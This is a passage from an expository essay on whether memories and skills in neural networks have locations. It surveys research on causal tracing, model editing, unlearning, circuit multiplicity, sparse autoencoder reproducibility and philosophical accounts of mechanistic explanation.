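Something similar can happen in a transformer, because every layer adds to the same vector and a large addition at one layer can outweigh the other layers' additions. Hase and colleagues suggest that this is why edits succeed at layers where tracing finds little. They conclude that tracing shows which activations carry information about the fact while the model processes a prompt, whereas editing shows where a change in the weights changes the answer. Researchers often edit a place to confirm that they have located a fact there, but a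 successful edit is weak evidence unless the same edit fails in other places.

Tracing did help researchers decide which token to edit, but not which layer. ROME works better on average when it targets the last token of the subject's name, where tracing had found a strong early effect, than when it targets other tokens.

Some edits may not change the fact they target. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that editing methods fail a simple test with negated sentences. It suggests that this is because the methods concentrate on one decisive token and the new answer, so an edit may link the name "Darrieux" to the word "English" while the words between them contribute little. Such an edit could pass the usual tests, which contain no negated sentences, without changing what the model would output if it took account of the whole sentence.

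The gap between tracing and editing also appears for skills. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) examines an intervention that helps models combine two skills. In a small model, applying the intervention to the first third of the layers gave 39.4 of the 44.2 points gained by applying it to all of them. In a larger model, the first third gave only 43.7 of 89.3 points, though each of the other two thirds gave less than 5. According to the paper, these figures show where the intervention works, but where the original failure comes from remains an open question.

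### Unlearning in the right weights and the wrong ones

Location might seem to matter more for removing a fact than for replacing one, since a new answer can override the old one, but removal has to act where the old one is stored. This is hard to test because a failure could mean either that location doesn't matter or that the method of locating the fact picked the wrong place. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, separated these possibilities using two language models with 7 and 8 billion weights and the questions about invented authors in TOFU.

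They looked at the feed-forward layers, whose output is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number that depends on the input:

$$M = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

Many researchers think that the vectors $v_i$, called value vectors, hold factual information. Lee and colleagues first tested three existing methods for finding the value vectors that matter to a given set of facts. They restricted unlearning to the top 10% of vectors ranked by each method and compared the results with unlearning in a random 10%. Their score, between 0 and 1, measures how well a model keeps other knowledge as it forgets more of the target facts. The random choice scored higher than the best locating method in both models, with 0.529 against 0.525 in one and 0.582 against 0.542 in the other.

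Then they made the right answer known in advance:

1. They trained a model on the authors it was supposed to remember, changing all its weights.
2. They chose 10% of the value vectors at random and taught the model the remaining authors by changing only those vectors.
3. They tried to remove these authors by changing only the same vectors, which is what a perfect locating method would recommend.
4. For comparison, they tried to remove them by changing a different random 10%.

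Lee and colleagues compared unlearning in the right place with unlearning in the wrong one, using four methods, two models and two scores, and found no clear benefit from the right place. The p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the place made no difference) was at least 0.3 in all 16 comparisons. With NPO, a common method, the first model scored 0.619 for the right vectors and 0.625 for the wrong ones. Repeated runs varied by about 0.01 to 0.02, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large one.

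They also tried a more direct kind of unlearning, training the chosen vectors to restore each feed-forward layer's outputs to what they were before the model learned about the authors. Vectors from the wrong place could do this about as well as those from the right place.

We can make the model with weights $u$ and $v$ answer 1 again by setting $u$ back to 1, or by leaving $u$ at 2 and setting $v$ to 0.5. The two resulting models give identical answers on every input. But changing only $v$ leaves what the model learned in $u$, so the model would give its old answer again if further training happened to return $v$ to 1. Methods can therefore be equally good at changing a model's answers while leaving very different amounts of what it learned in its weights.

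Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, found that existing unlearning methods often leave traces of the knowledge in a model's weights. They identified weight vectors that encode particular concepts by checking which words each vector makes more likely. Unlearning hardly changed these vectors but mostly stopped the model from using them. Damaging the vectors directly removed the knowledge and made it harder for an attacker to recover.

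### Private details in chosen weights

Testing whether unlearning reaches the right weights requires knowing which weights are right. Attribution methods score each part of a network by how much it seems to contribute to an answer, but a new method's agreement with one of them doesn't show that either is correct. Both could select weights that are active for many different facts. This is a real risk, because a 2024 study by Chang and colleagues found that attribution picked out largely the same neurons for different memorised texts. Intervening on the weights a method selects is an independent check that they matter, but it doesn't show that the fact was stored there, as ROME's success at so many layers demonstrates.

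Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this circularity by choosing the place before training the models on the data. They continued training two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on ordinary text mixed with information about 1,200 invented people, such as their email addresses and driver's licence numbers. They divided the people into six groups of 200 and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights in most of the network. Text about a person changed only that group's weights, while ordinary text changed all of them. The researchers then used unlearning methods to try to remove details about people in three of the groups while keeping those about people in the other three.

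To measure precision, they scored each weight by signs that unlearning had acted on it, such as how far it had moved or whether it had moved back towards its old value. Precision is the probability that a random weight from the right place scores higher than a random weight from elsewhere, so guessing gives 0.5. For each method, they used the way of scoring that favoured it most. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which try to locate knowledge before removing it, had a precision of 0.500 or 0.501 for every type of detail in both models. SimNPO, which adjusts all the weights to make the unwanted answers less likely, reached between 0.512 and 0.516.

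Boglioni and colleagues also tested OracleGrad, a simple method that they supplied with the correct weights to change. Its precision of 0.91 is expected because it could change only those weights, but its other results are informative. For email addresses in the larger model, they were as follows.

| Method | Target details still reproduced | Other people's details reproduced | Change in general knowledge score | Precision |
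|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 37.1% | 69.2% | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 9.8% | 100% | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 | 0.911 |

MemFlex did as well as OracleGrad on these measures without any precision. A difference appeared when the researchers trained the models further on other invented people and then tried 200 times to extract each target's details. Models treated with MemFlex or AlphaEdit revealed many of the email addresses that had supposedly been removed, while those treated with OracleGrad revealed the fewest. But SimNPO was as resistant as OracleGrad for phone and licence numbers, and the larger model leaked no phone numbers after MemFlex.

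These results seem to conflict with those of Lee and colleagues, who found no benefit from knowing the place, but differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement. Lee and colleagues used the same unlearning method in the right and wrong places, whereas Boglioni and colleagues did not try OracleGrad on the wrong weights, so some of its advantage may come from the method itself. Boglioni and colleagues also put the people to forget and the people to remember in different weights, so an unlearning method restricted to the right weights automatically avoided the weights that held the people to remember. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the authors to remember could be anywhere, including in the vectors that held the authors to forget. Lee and colleagues also did not try to bring the forgotten material back by further training, which is where OracleGrad's advantage was clearest.

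Both results would make sense if targeting the right weights mattered little for a model's answers immediately after unlearning but more for whether the knowledge can return. Researchers could test this by running the same unlearning method on the right weights in one copy of a model and the wrong weights in another, then training both copies further.

### Whether ordinary learning leaves a trace like a planted one

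A planted trace shows that a network can keep a set of memories in a part of its weights that researchers chose, but not that networks normally do so. Claim 5, that a memory occupies a delimited place, is true in both experiments because the researchers made it true. Likewise, the memory that Vetere and colleagues planted in mice doesn't show that ordinary experience produces the same brain state.

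LACUNA contains some evidence about ordinary learning. Its models did not memorise the details well enough to be useful when a group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, and 5% was the smallest share that worked. Models that could use all their weights memorised more than those restricted to 5%, which suggests that training spreads such details more widely when nothing prevents it. LACUNA also put the details of 200 people in the same weights, so it doesn't show that any one person's email address has its own weights. Boglioni and colleagues accept that storage in ordinary networks may not be very localised, and suggest that developers who have to train on sensitive data should confine it to chosen weights from the start.

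Planting facts in a model can provide a fair test of locating methods, and some methods pass it. In *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026), researchers planted invented facts in known parts of a model with 7 billion weights, and their locating method scored 0.98 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. But the place where a fact was stored matched the better place to remove it in only 17 of 36 cases, about what tossing a coin would achieve. In 35 of the 36 cases, changing a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, worked better than changing the model's original weights. So even knowing accurately where a fact is stored may not help much in choosing where to remove it.

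### Faces in a model that learned them freely

The best evidence that location can help comes from models that learn from both images and text. Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Identity Lives*, trained such models on invented people, each with a photograph and facts such as where they live. The training could change all the language layers, so the researchers didn't decide where the facts would go. They looked for the place in three ways:

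- They used causal tracing, swapping one person's photograph for another's instead of adding noise. The strongest effects in the feed-forward modules were in the early to middle layers.
- They copied weights from the trained model into the original model, which had never learned about these people. Copying the feed-forward weights alone restored about 79% of the improvement that they got from copying the attention weights as well, and copying the attention weights alone restored 58%.
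- They estimated how far the weights that matter for facts about a person overlap with those that matter for describing the image, such as the colour of the person's hair. The overlap was smallest in the feed-forward modules of the language layers.

Copying weights into a model that lacks the knowledge gives better evidence of storage than editing does, because that model has no old answer to override and its new answers must come from what the copied weights contribute. The percentages for the feed-forward and attention weights add up to more than 100, so the two must partly duplicate each other or depend on each other in some other way. This is evidence that the facts are mostly in one kind of module, but not that they are only there.

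The researchers then tried to make a model forget some of the people, using the same unlearning objective each time and changing only which layers the objective could update. The table gives the share of answers that correctly revealed something about a person.

| Layers updated | People to forget | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| None (before unlearning) | 84.0% | 83.4% |
| All language layers | 60.0% | 73.5% |
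| Feed-forward, strongest tracing effect | 50.0% | 76.8% |
| Feed-forward, middling effect | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| Feed-forward, weakest effect | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| Feed-forward, chosen at random | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Attention, around its strongest effect | 74.0% | 76.5% |

The layers with the strongest tracing effect were the best place to intervene. Updating randomly chosen layers, or those with the weakest effect, destroyed the model's knowledge of everybody. Attention layers were a poor target even though they showed strong tracing effects, probably because they pass on information from elsewhere. The researchers then retrained the models on some of the forgotten people. With their full method, which also trains the model to keep describing the photographs correctly, knowledge of the other forgotten people recovered by 2.3 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points when the same unlearning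 objective was applied to all layers.

Knowing the location clearly helped in this case, and nobody had planted the capability there. However, the table gives only one stopping point for each set of layers, and a gentler update to the random layers might have done less damage. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing methods at many degrees of forgetting. Ko and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and they point out that their tidy profiles may produce sharper localisation than facts repeated across the web would.

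Their results also show that the place depends on how the question identifies the person. The feed-forward modules that mattered were in layers 0 to 5 when the question gave a name, and in layers 7 to 12 when it showed a photograph. Recalling where Jane Doe lives from her name and recalling it from her face are therefore partly separate capabilities, although the fact is the same. Researchers who want to remove the fact would have to address both capabilities.

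### Skills that move during training

Researchers who locate a part before changing the network assume that the same part will matter afterwards. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested this in two language models with 7 and 8 billion weights. They trained each model further on a task, repeatedly mapping the circuit for that task and measuring how much each connection's effect on the answer had changed. Circuits shifted considerably during training, even for tasks the model could already do. The changes were much larger in attention than in the feed-forward modules. Chen and colleagues relate this to earlier research that found a rough division of labour, in which attention carries out skills such as continuing a repeated pattern and feed-forward modules hold facts.

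Chen and colleagues then compared three ways of training a model on arithmetic while trying to preserve its ability to answer general science questions. One changed all the weights, one changed only the 800 weight matrices they had identified as important, and one changed 800 matrices chosen at random in the same proportions. Changing only some of the weights was better than changing all of them, but the identified matrices were not clearly better than the random ones. The benefit seems to have come from changing fewer weights rather than from choosing the right ones. They think the identified set left out matrices that would have become important later, and that freezing those held the model back. When they chose the matrices by looking at the circuit after ordinary training, both abilities improved substantially, but this method requires doing the ordinary training first.

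They also used unlearning to compare a body of knowledge with a skill. For biological knowledge, the model forgot 73.6% when they updated the identified parts, 71.6% when they updated random parts and 68.5% when they updated everything. For continuing a repeated pattern, the figures were 95.5%, 95.2% and 87.3%. So updating the identified parts rather than random ones increased forgetting by 2 percentage points for knowledge and 0.3 points for the skill. Chen and colleagues expected the advantage to be larger for knowledge, but even there it is small, and much smaller than the one Ko and colleagues found for faces.

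### How much the memories overlap

How much the unwanted knowledge shares with everything else may matter more than where it is. Suppose the two-weight model has weights (2, −0.25), so that it answers 1 to the input $a$ = (0.6, 0.8) and 2 to the input $c$ = (1, 0). The standard way to lower the answer to $a$ by training is to move the weights in the direction opposite to $a$. Moving them by (−0.6, −0.8) lowers the answer to $a$ to 0, but also lowers the answer to $c$ from 2 to 1.4. As before, the answer to an input perpendicular to $a$, such as $b$, would not change. The drop of 0.6 in the answer to $c$ equals the overlap between $a$ and $c$, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

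Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested this idea in real networks. They trained six language models with 254 million weights each on English Wikipedia. They confined what the models learned from biology articles to a small group of neurons and attention heads in every layer for part of the training, and varied how long they did this. The longer they did it, the more the models' activations for biology articles separated from those for other articles. They then used three unlearning methods to remove biology from each model, without giving the methods any information about where it was.

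Under two of the methods, the models with the most separation lost about four times less of their other abilities than the model with the least, at the same degree of forgetting. Under the third they lost 1.3 times less, but the results for different models overlapped too much to be sure of the difference. The experiment tested forgetting a whole subject, biology, rather than a single fact. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed other things besides the overlap. Location is likely one of them, because they produced the separation by giving biology its own part of the network. The experiment therefore can't completely distinguish the effect of less overlap from the effect of a more definite place. It does show that a place can help even an unlearning method that has no information about it, because the network's structure limits the damage.

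### Trying a small change first

Most of this research concerns facts. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) gives a practical reason: a fact has a subject, a relation and an answer, so researchers know what to change and how to tell whether they have changed it. It also warns that findings about facts may not hold for other kinds of learning.

The evidence on more complex behaviour is mixed. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), researchers corrected mistakes made by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. They trained models from five families on the corrections, changing either any layer or only the layers that seemed responsible for the mistakes. In Alibaba's Qwen, the restricted training reduced the burden on the overseer by 84% to 86% in three runs and left the model's other abilities intact. It made Nemo and Google's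 Gemma collapse, eroded behaviour that OLMo-3 was supposed to keep, and gave unstable results in Phi-4.

Making a small change and observing the result may be an easier way to choose an intervention than first locating the memory. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) compares several ways of predicting whether pushing a model's activations in a certain direction will change a particular memory without damaging neighbouring ones. The memory's apparent location added little to the predictions. The response to a weak push was by far the best predictor of the effects of stronger pushes, in three different models. This fits De Brigard's argument, because a researcher can find that changing a part changes what the system recalls, and use that result to choose the next intervention, before knowing whether the part contains a record of anything.

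## Whether there is one correct place

Experiments that compare changing a network in the right place with changing it in the wrong place assume that there is one right place. This was true where researchers had planted the facts themselves. In a network that learned freely, several proposed places might all pass the tests. Kwon and colleagues' formula gives a mild example, because the part of the weights it assigns to cats depends on the other classes in the comparison. Different proposed places can also pass when the comparison stays the same.

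### Two accounts of one small network

XOR gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can compute it with three neurons and an output. Neuron A adds the inputs, neuron B is 1 only if both inputs are 1, and neuron C copies the first input. The output is A − 2B, so C does not affect it.

| Inputs | A | B | C | Output (A − 2B) | C − B | A − B − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
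| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One account of this network is that A registers whether at least one input is 1, B registers whether both are, and the network outputs 1 if at least one is but not both. Researchers test such accounts with interchange interventions. They copy a value from a run on one input into a run on another and check whether the output changes as the account predicts. If we copy B from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (1, 0), the output becomes 1 − 2 = −1. Any output below 0.5 counts as 0, so this matches the account's prediction of 0. Every other swap of A or B also matches the account's prediction.

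A rival account is that the network computes whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then outputs 1 if either is true. No single neuron computes either value. But C − B is 1 only when the first input alone is 1, and A − B − C is 1 only when the second alone is. These are two perpendicular directions in the activations, and their values add up to the output. If we change the value along one and keep the other fixed, the output always changes as the rival account predicts. The two accounts describe different steps in different places, and both pass this kind of test perfectly.

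Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched for such rivals systematically. They trained a network with two middle layers of three neurons each on XOR, and followed the two strategies that researchers use on larger models:

- Find the place, then interpret it. They looked for circuits that gave every right answer with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. On average, each circuit allowed about 536 ways of reading its neurons as logical steps such as "and" and "or" that fitted the activations.
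- Choose an algorithm, then look for its place. They tried only two algorithms. Both fitted the network perfectly under interchange interventions, in 159 different placements overall.

Méloux and colleagues found more than 45,000 explanations of one tiny network. Most were incompatible with one another, which the paper defines as proposing different algorithms for the same behaviour or putting the same algorithm in different places.

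When the researchers increased the middle layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logical rules at once reduced the number, but only up to about four rules. The researchers could not check every circuit in a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. These are very small networks on simple tasks, so the results do not show how many explanations a language model allows.

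### A map that fits anything

To match an algorithm to a language model, researchers need an alignment map, which translates a layer's activations into the algorithm's variables and back. C − B and A − B − C form part of such a map. Like most researchers' maps, it is linear, meaning that every variable is a fixed weighted sum of activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if non-linear maps are also allowed, then under certain assumptions any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.

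The proof works because an unrestricted map can act as a look-up table. If every input produces a different pattern of activations, the map can label each pattern with the values the algorithm's variables should have. When a swap calls for a combination of values that no input produces, the map can translate it into any activations that give the required output. The swap then succeeds because the map itself carries out the algorithm.

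Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps on the Pythia language models, using the task of completing sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The maps fitted the chosen algorithm perfectly to untrained models with random weights. For a model with 410 million weights, the most flexible map fitted almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The fit of linear maps roughly followed the model's ability and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

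The result for random weights is the most damaging to localisation. An untrained network has neither a capability to be located nor any lasting change from learning, so claim 1 is false of it. If a method still finds the algorithm there, it provides no evidence about where the algorithm is in a trained network.

### Features that depend on the seed

Researchers often treat the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds as the features the model uses. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether a second autoencoder would find the same features as the first. They trained two on one layer of Pythia-160M with the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed for their starting weights. They matched the features one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity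 between its directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction.

Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared, and for larger autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were. Even with nine autoencoders for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared features were easy to interpret, so they weren't simply noise.

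Larger autoencoders overlapped less in the features they found. If a layer had a fixed list of features, the overlap should have grown with size, because larger autoencoders would come closer to the complete list. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder offers a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses. The overlap also depends on the method. Longer training increased it, and earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller autoencoders of a different design, had reported that more than 90% of features were shared. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 follow-up, warns in its subtitle that functional behaviour "does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

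### Rival circuits in language models

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for rival circuits in pretrained language models. They studied a simple copying task, in which a model sees a sequence of words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to continue it. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using common words for some and rarer words for others. The circuits contained different connections for different kinds of word, but connections found with one kind also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance. Repeating the search with the same kind of word also gave different circuits, so the method seems to pick one of many interchangeable versions.

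In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied the method instead of the words and got a less reassuring result. Mahale searched GPT-2 small for the circuit that names who received something, using 15,840 combinations of settings from published research. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. About 48% of the circuits lay mainly in the early layers and 44% mainly in the late ones, and the median pair shared only 4% of its connections. The circuits also agreed in function hardly more than chance would predict.

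Much of the disagreement about layers comes from circuit size. Large circuits tended to lie in the early layers and small ones in the late layers, so researchers who ask for circuits of different sizes are partly asking different questions. Two randomly chosen combinations of settings disagreed about the layers 57% of the time. When their circuits were the same size, they disagreed only 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits of the same size. So the network constrains which layers are found, but only loosely. Mahale studied only one model and one task.

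*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examined how much of a proposed location is necessary. It followed a demonstration by the company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from a language model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz asked three smaller models similar questions, which they could answer only by way of an intermediate name. Yavuz then copied in the activations of 12 selected neurons from a simpler question whose answer was that name. This made the models prefer the intermediate name in 28 of 32 cases, while copying the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

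Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. For the *Lion King* question in one model, four neurons were enough to reverse the preference. In 17 of the 28 cases, two groups with no neuron in common were each enough. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident of its answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the line between less and more confident cases after seeing some of the results, so the link with confidence needs confirmation.

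This pattern is expected because the neurons' effects roughly add up. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the right answer's lead by 1. If the lead is 4, any five neurons reverse it, and the 12 neurons include two separate groups of five. If the lead is 7, reversing it takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight share at least four. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases, so the first case has several "places" only because the question was which groups are enough to change the answer.

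### From many places to none

These results suggest an argument against location in general:

1. If a capability had a location independent of anyone's description, facts about the network would settle which of two conflicting locations was right.
2. Conflicting locations pass the tests that researchers use to establish such facts.
3. What decides between them is the researcher's choice of method, seed or circuit size.
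4. So location is a feature of the description, not of the network.

The conclusion is close to what Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, calls structural idealism, the view that structures are constructs people impose on experience to organise and predict it. Structural realists hold instead that the structures exist independently and science discovers them.

The argument infers facts from tests too quickly. Two candidates may both pass a test because the test is weak, as it must be if untrained networks also pass it. Descriptions can also differ without conflicting. French maps once measured longitude from Paris instead of Greenwich, so they gave Seattle a different longitude, but every accurate map puts Seattle north of Portland. Similarly, either account of the XOR network is enough to fill in the whole table, and both give the same numbers.

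### Stricter tests

The most direct reply is to restrict the permitted maps. Linear maps did much better than flexible ones at distinguishing trained models from untrained ones, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot formally justify preferring them. Some features also seem to be encoded in ways that linear maps miss. A linear restriction wouldn't help in the XOR network, because C − B and A − B − C are already linear. The rival account is still open to objection, because it separates two cases that only C distinguishes, and deleting C changes none of the answers. A rule against relying on parts the network doesn't use would exclude it. Méloux and colleagues doubt that a general preference for simplicity would leave only one explanation, and ask whether a single extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss an otherwise successful one.

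Another reply is to require explanations to predict results on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on different names, it scored low, as one would expect of a look-up table. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues more generally that explanations fitting the observed data equally well can differ arbitrarily on unseen data, so new data can tell them apart. This doesn't help with the XOR network, which has only four inputs, so there is nothing new to predict.

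Better controls can also rule out neurons that seem, by the usual standards, to be part of a model's knowledge. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a small model answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities. This reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, and the effect carried over to new questions, whereas zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with values from other questions about capitals also did almost nothing, because the values hardly varied. The answers depended on this nearly constant signal, but there was no evidence that it carried information about any particular capital.

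### Several true descriptions

Williams and colleagues reject what they call the "One True Decomposition", the assumption that a network has one natural division into parts regardless of what we want to explain. Biologists can treat a neuron's firing as a basic activity when they study a circuit, then explain the firing itself by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is the only real one. On this view, it isn't necessarily a problem that a larger autoencoder splits one feature into several narrower ones. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a particular purpose.

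This fits nested descriptions well, but it doesn't settle every conflict. Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the purpose and the kind of simplification fixed, and rival descriptions still passed the tests. If two researchers want to know which layers to monitor, and one names the early layers and the other the late ones, telling them that both descriptions are useful doesn't help. They need to show that they were asking different questions, as Mahale's results on circuit size partly do, or find a test that separates their answers.

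### Explanations waiting in the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the opposing view, that a trained network already contains explanations which researchers can extract. They use "ur-explanation" for the ideal account of a network's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They count a researcher's explanation as faithful to the extent that it matches the network's activations at every layer, not only its outputs.

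Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt a well-known defence of scientific realism, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. They argue that a network's success on inputs it has never seen would also be a miracle if its internal states corresponded to nothing in the world. They then apply the same reasoning to a researcher's explanation of the network. If the explanation correctly predicts the activations at each layer, and interventions confirm it, it would be a miracle if it did not roughly match the ur-explanation.

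This is a good reason to think there is something to find, but it doesn't support Ayonrinde and Jaburi's further conclusion that the ur-explanation is unique. Both accounts of the XOR network succeed, and neither success is a miracle, because each follows from the same arithmetic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement that an explanation match every layer would still exclude many of the rivals that match only outputs. They also accept that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts, goals and desired precision, which brings them closer to Williams and colleagues than their talk of a single target suggests.

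Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the whole programme depends on a further conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the principle is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable intelligence, and in its weak form, that they can understand most of its important behaviour. The danger is that networks might rely on "alien concepts" that nobody could translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that the principle is true, but call on others to formalise and prove it.

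Evidence for the principle is harder to interpret when more than one explanation passes the tests. If thousands pass, some are likely to be easy to understand, and people will tend to choose those. Finding an understandable explanation then shows less about how the network works than it would if only one had passed.

### A place or the only place

The results show that passing the usual tests does not establish that a location is the single right one. They are weaker evidence against claim 3, that a distinguishable part belongs to a particular memory or skill. The neurons Yavuz selected for one question had a similar effect when the question was reworded and a much weaker effect on other questions. A part can therefore matter more to one capability than to others, even if a different part would work equally well.

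Claim 5 needs more qualification. A capability can be located in one specific part of a network and also in others. But a feature found by one autoencoder may have no counterpart in another, and the layers a circuit occupies may depend on how large a circuit the researcher asked for. A claim about location therefore has to specify the method, the comparison and how much of the effect that location accounts for.

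The test must also be able to detect a difference when one exists. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked theirs by training small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Direct interventions had confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the method detected the difference in both structure and function. This makes its finding of no such difference between common and rare words more credible.

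## Explanations that name no place

A researcher who explains a capability without locating it doesn't have to choose between rival circuits. Under Claim 6, every such explanation is inadequate because it leaves out the part responsible for the capability. We can test this claim by checking which questions these explanations answer. There are at least four kinds, which explain a network by how developers trained it, what it reliably does, the sub-tasks it carries out, or the examples it learned from.

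### The training recipe

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The code sets the architecture (how the layers connect), the objective (the loss that training reduces) and the learning rule (how the weights change at each step). Students can learn to understand all three. Training then produces millions of weights. Researchers can read every weight, but Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt able to say how such a network tells a cat from a dog. They concluded that, at least for the moment, we understand networks best through the process that makes them. They recommended that neuroscientists likewise concentrate on how brains develop and learn.

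Their main argument is about how far a skill can be compressed into a short set of rules. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go at the highest level, and recognising objects is probably more like Go. For example, people know that clowns often hold balloons, and no principle would let anyone work this out. Such facts come from the world, and a network needs many numbers to store them.

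This is a good reason not to expect a short description of a whole network, but a weaker reason to give up on describing one capability, because facts about balloons have nothing to do with how a network adds. The small network that learned to add as on a clock face can be described briefly as placing the numbers on a circle. Lillicrap and Kording also allowed that people might one day find a compact language for describing trained networks.

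A more common complaint is that the recipe explains too little. Much the same architecture, objective and learning rule can produce networks that translate, play chess or name landmarks, so these factors can't explain why a network has one of these capabilities rather than another. Millière and Buckner argue in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that knowing a language model's objective, architecture and size is not enough to explain its performance. The training data provide part of the missing explanation. In their 2026 survey, they note that people can often trace a capability back to the data afterwards, as when a model plays plausible chess moves after training on thousands of games. But developers cannot reliably predict every capability before training.

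Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020), in *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?*, raise a related worry about neuroscience. If what a network computes simply emerges from training, it is unclear which hypotheses about neural mechanisms scientists should test. One approach they recommend is to study networks simple enough to solve mathematically. The model that multiplies its input by a weight $u$ and then by a weight $v$ is an example. Suppose the right answer is always $s$ times the input, and that $u$ and $v$ start equal and small. If training takes very small steps, the product $w = uv$ changes according to

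$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 2w(s-w)$$

The product grows slowly while it is small, then quickly, then levels off. Starting from 0.01, it gets halfway to a target of 2 after 1.3 units of time and halfway to a target of 1 after 2.3. A model with only one weight follows $dw/dt = s-w$ and gets halfway after about 0.7 units, whatever the target. So the two-layer model learns strong regularities before weak ones, while the one-layer model learns them at the same pace.

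Saxe and colleagues use results of this kind to explain why children distinguish animals from plants before they distinguish roses from daisies. The broad distinction accounts for more of the variation in things' properties, so a network with several layers learns it earlier. This explanation answers a contrast question (why one distinction comes before the other) and a change question (what would happen with fewer layers) without locating either distinction in the network.

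### What the model can do

Bennett and Hacker took remembering to be retaining an ability, but it isn't obvious how to tell whether a model has a given ability. A single right answer may be a coincidence. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine Kevin, who correctly sorts Ming vases from forgeries. He may have memorised which of these vases are forgeries, or he may be picking out the ones in bad condition, which happen to be the forgeries. A model instructed to output 57 whatever it is asked will give the right answer to 23 + 34 without adding.

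Harding and Sharadin's definition excludes such cases. A model can do X if there are some background conditions, such as a suitable prompt, in which the following holds reliably: if the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is directed at doing X, then the model succeeds at X. They call this condition "trying", without implying that the model has intentions. They propose a test for it that uses only inputs and outputs:

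- The output changes when the input changes in a way that matters to the task. Asking about the Eiffel Tower instead of the Space Needle should change "Seattle" to "Paris".
- The output stays the same when the input changes in a way that doesn't matter, such as a rewording of the question.

An evaluator discards the outputs that fail this test and calculates the success rate among the rest. If a model gives 100 answers, 60 pass the test and 54 of those are correct, its success rate is 90%, even though it answered only 54% of the questions correctly. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model "tries" on only a narrow range of questions.

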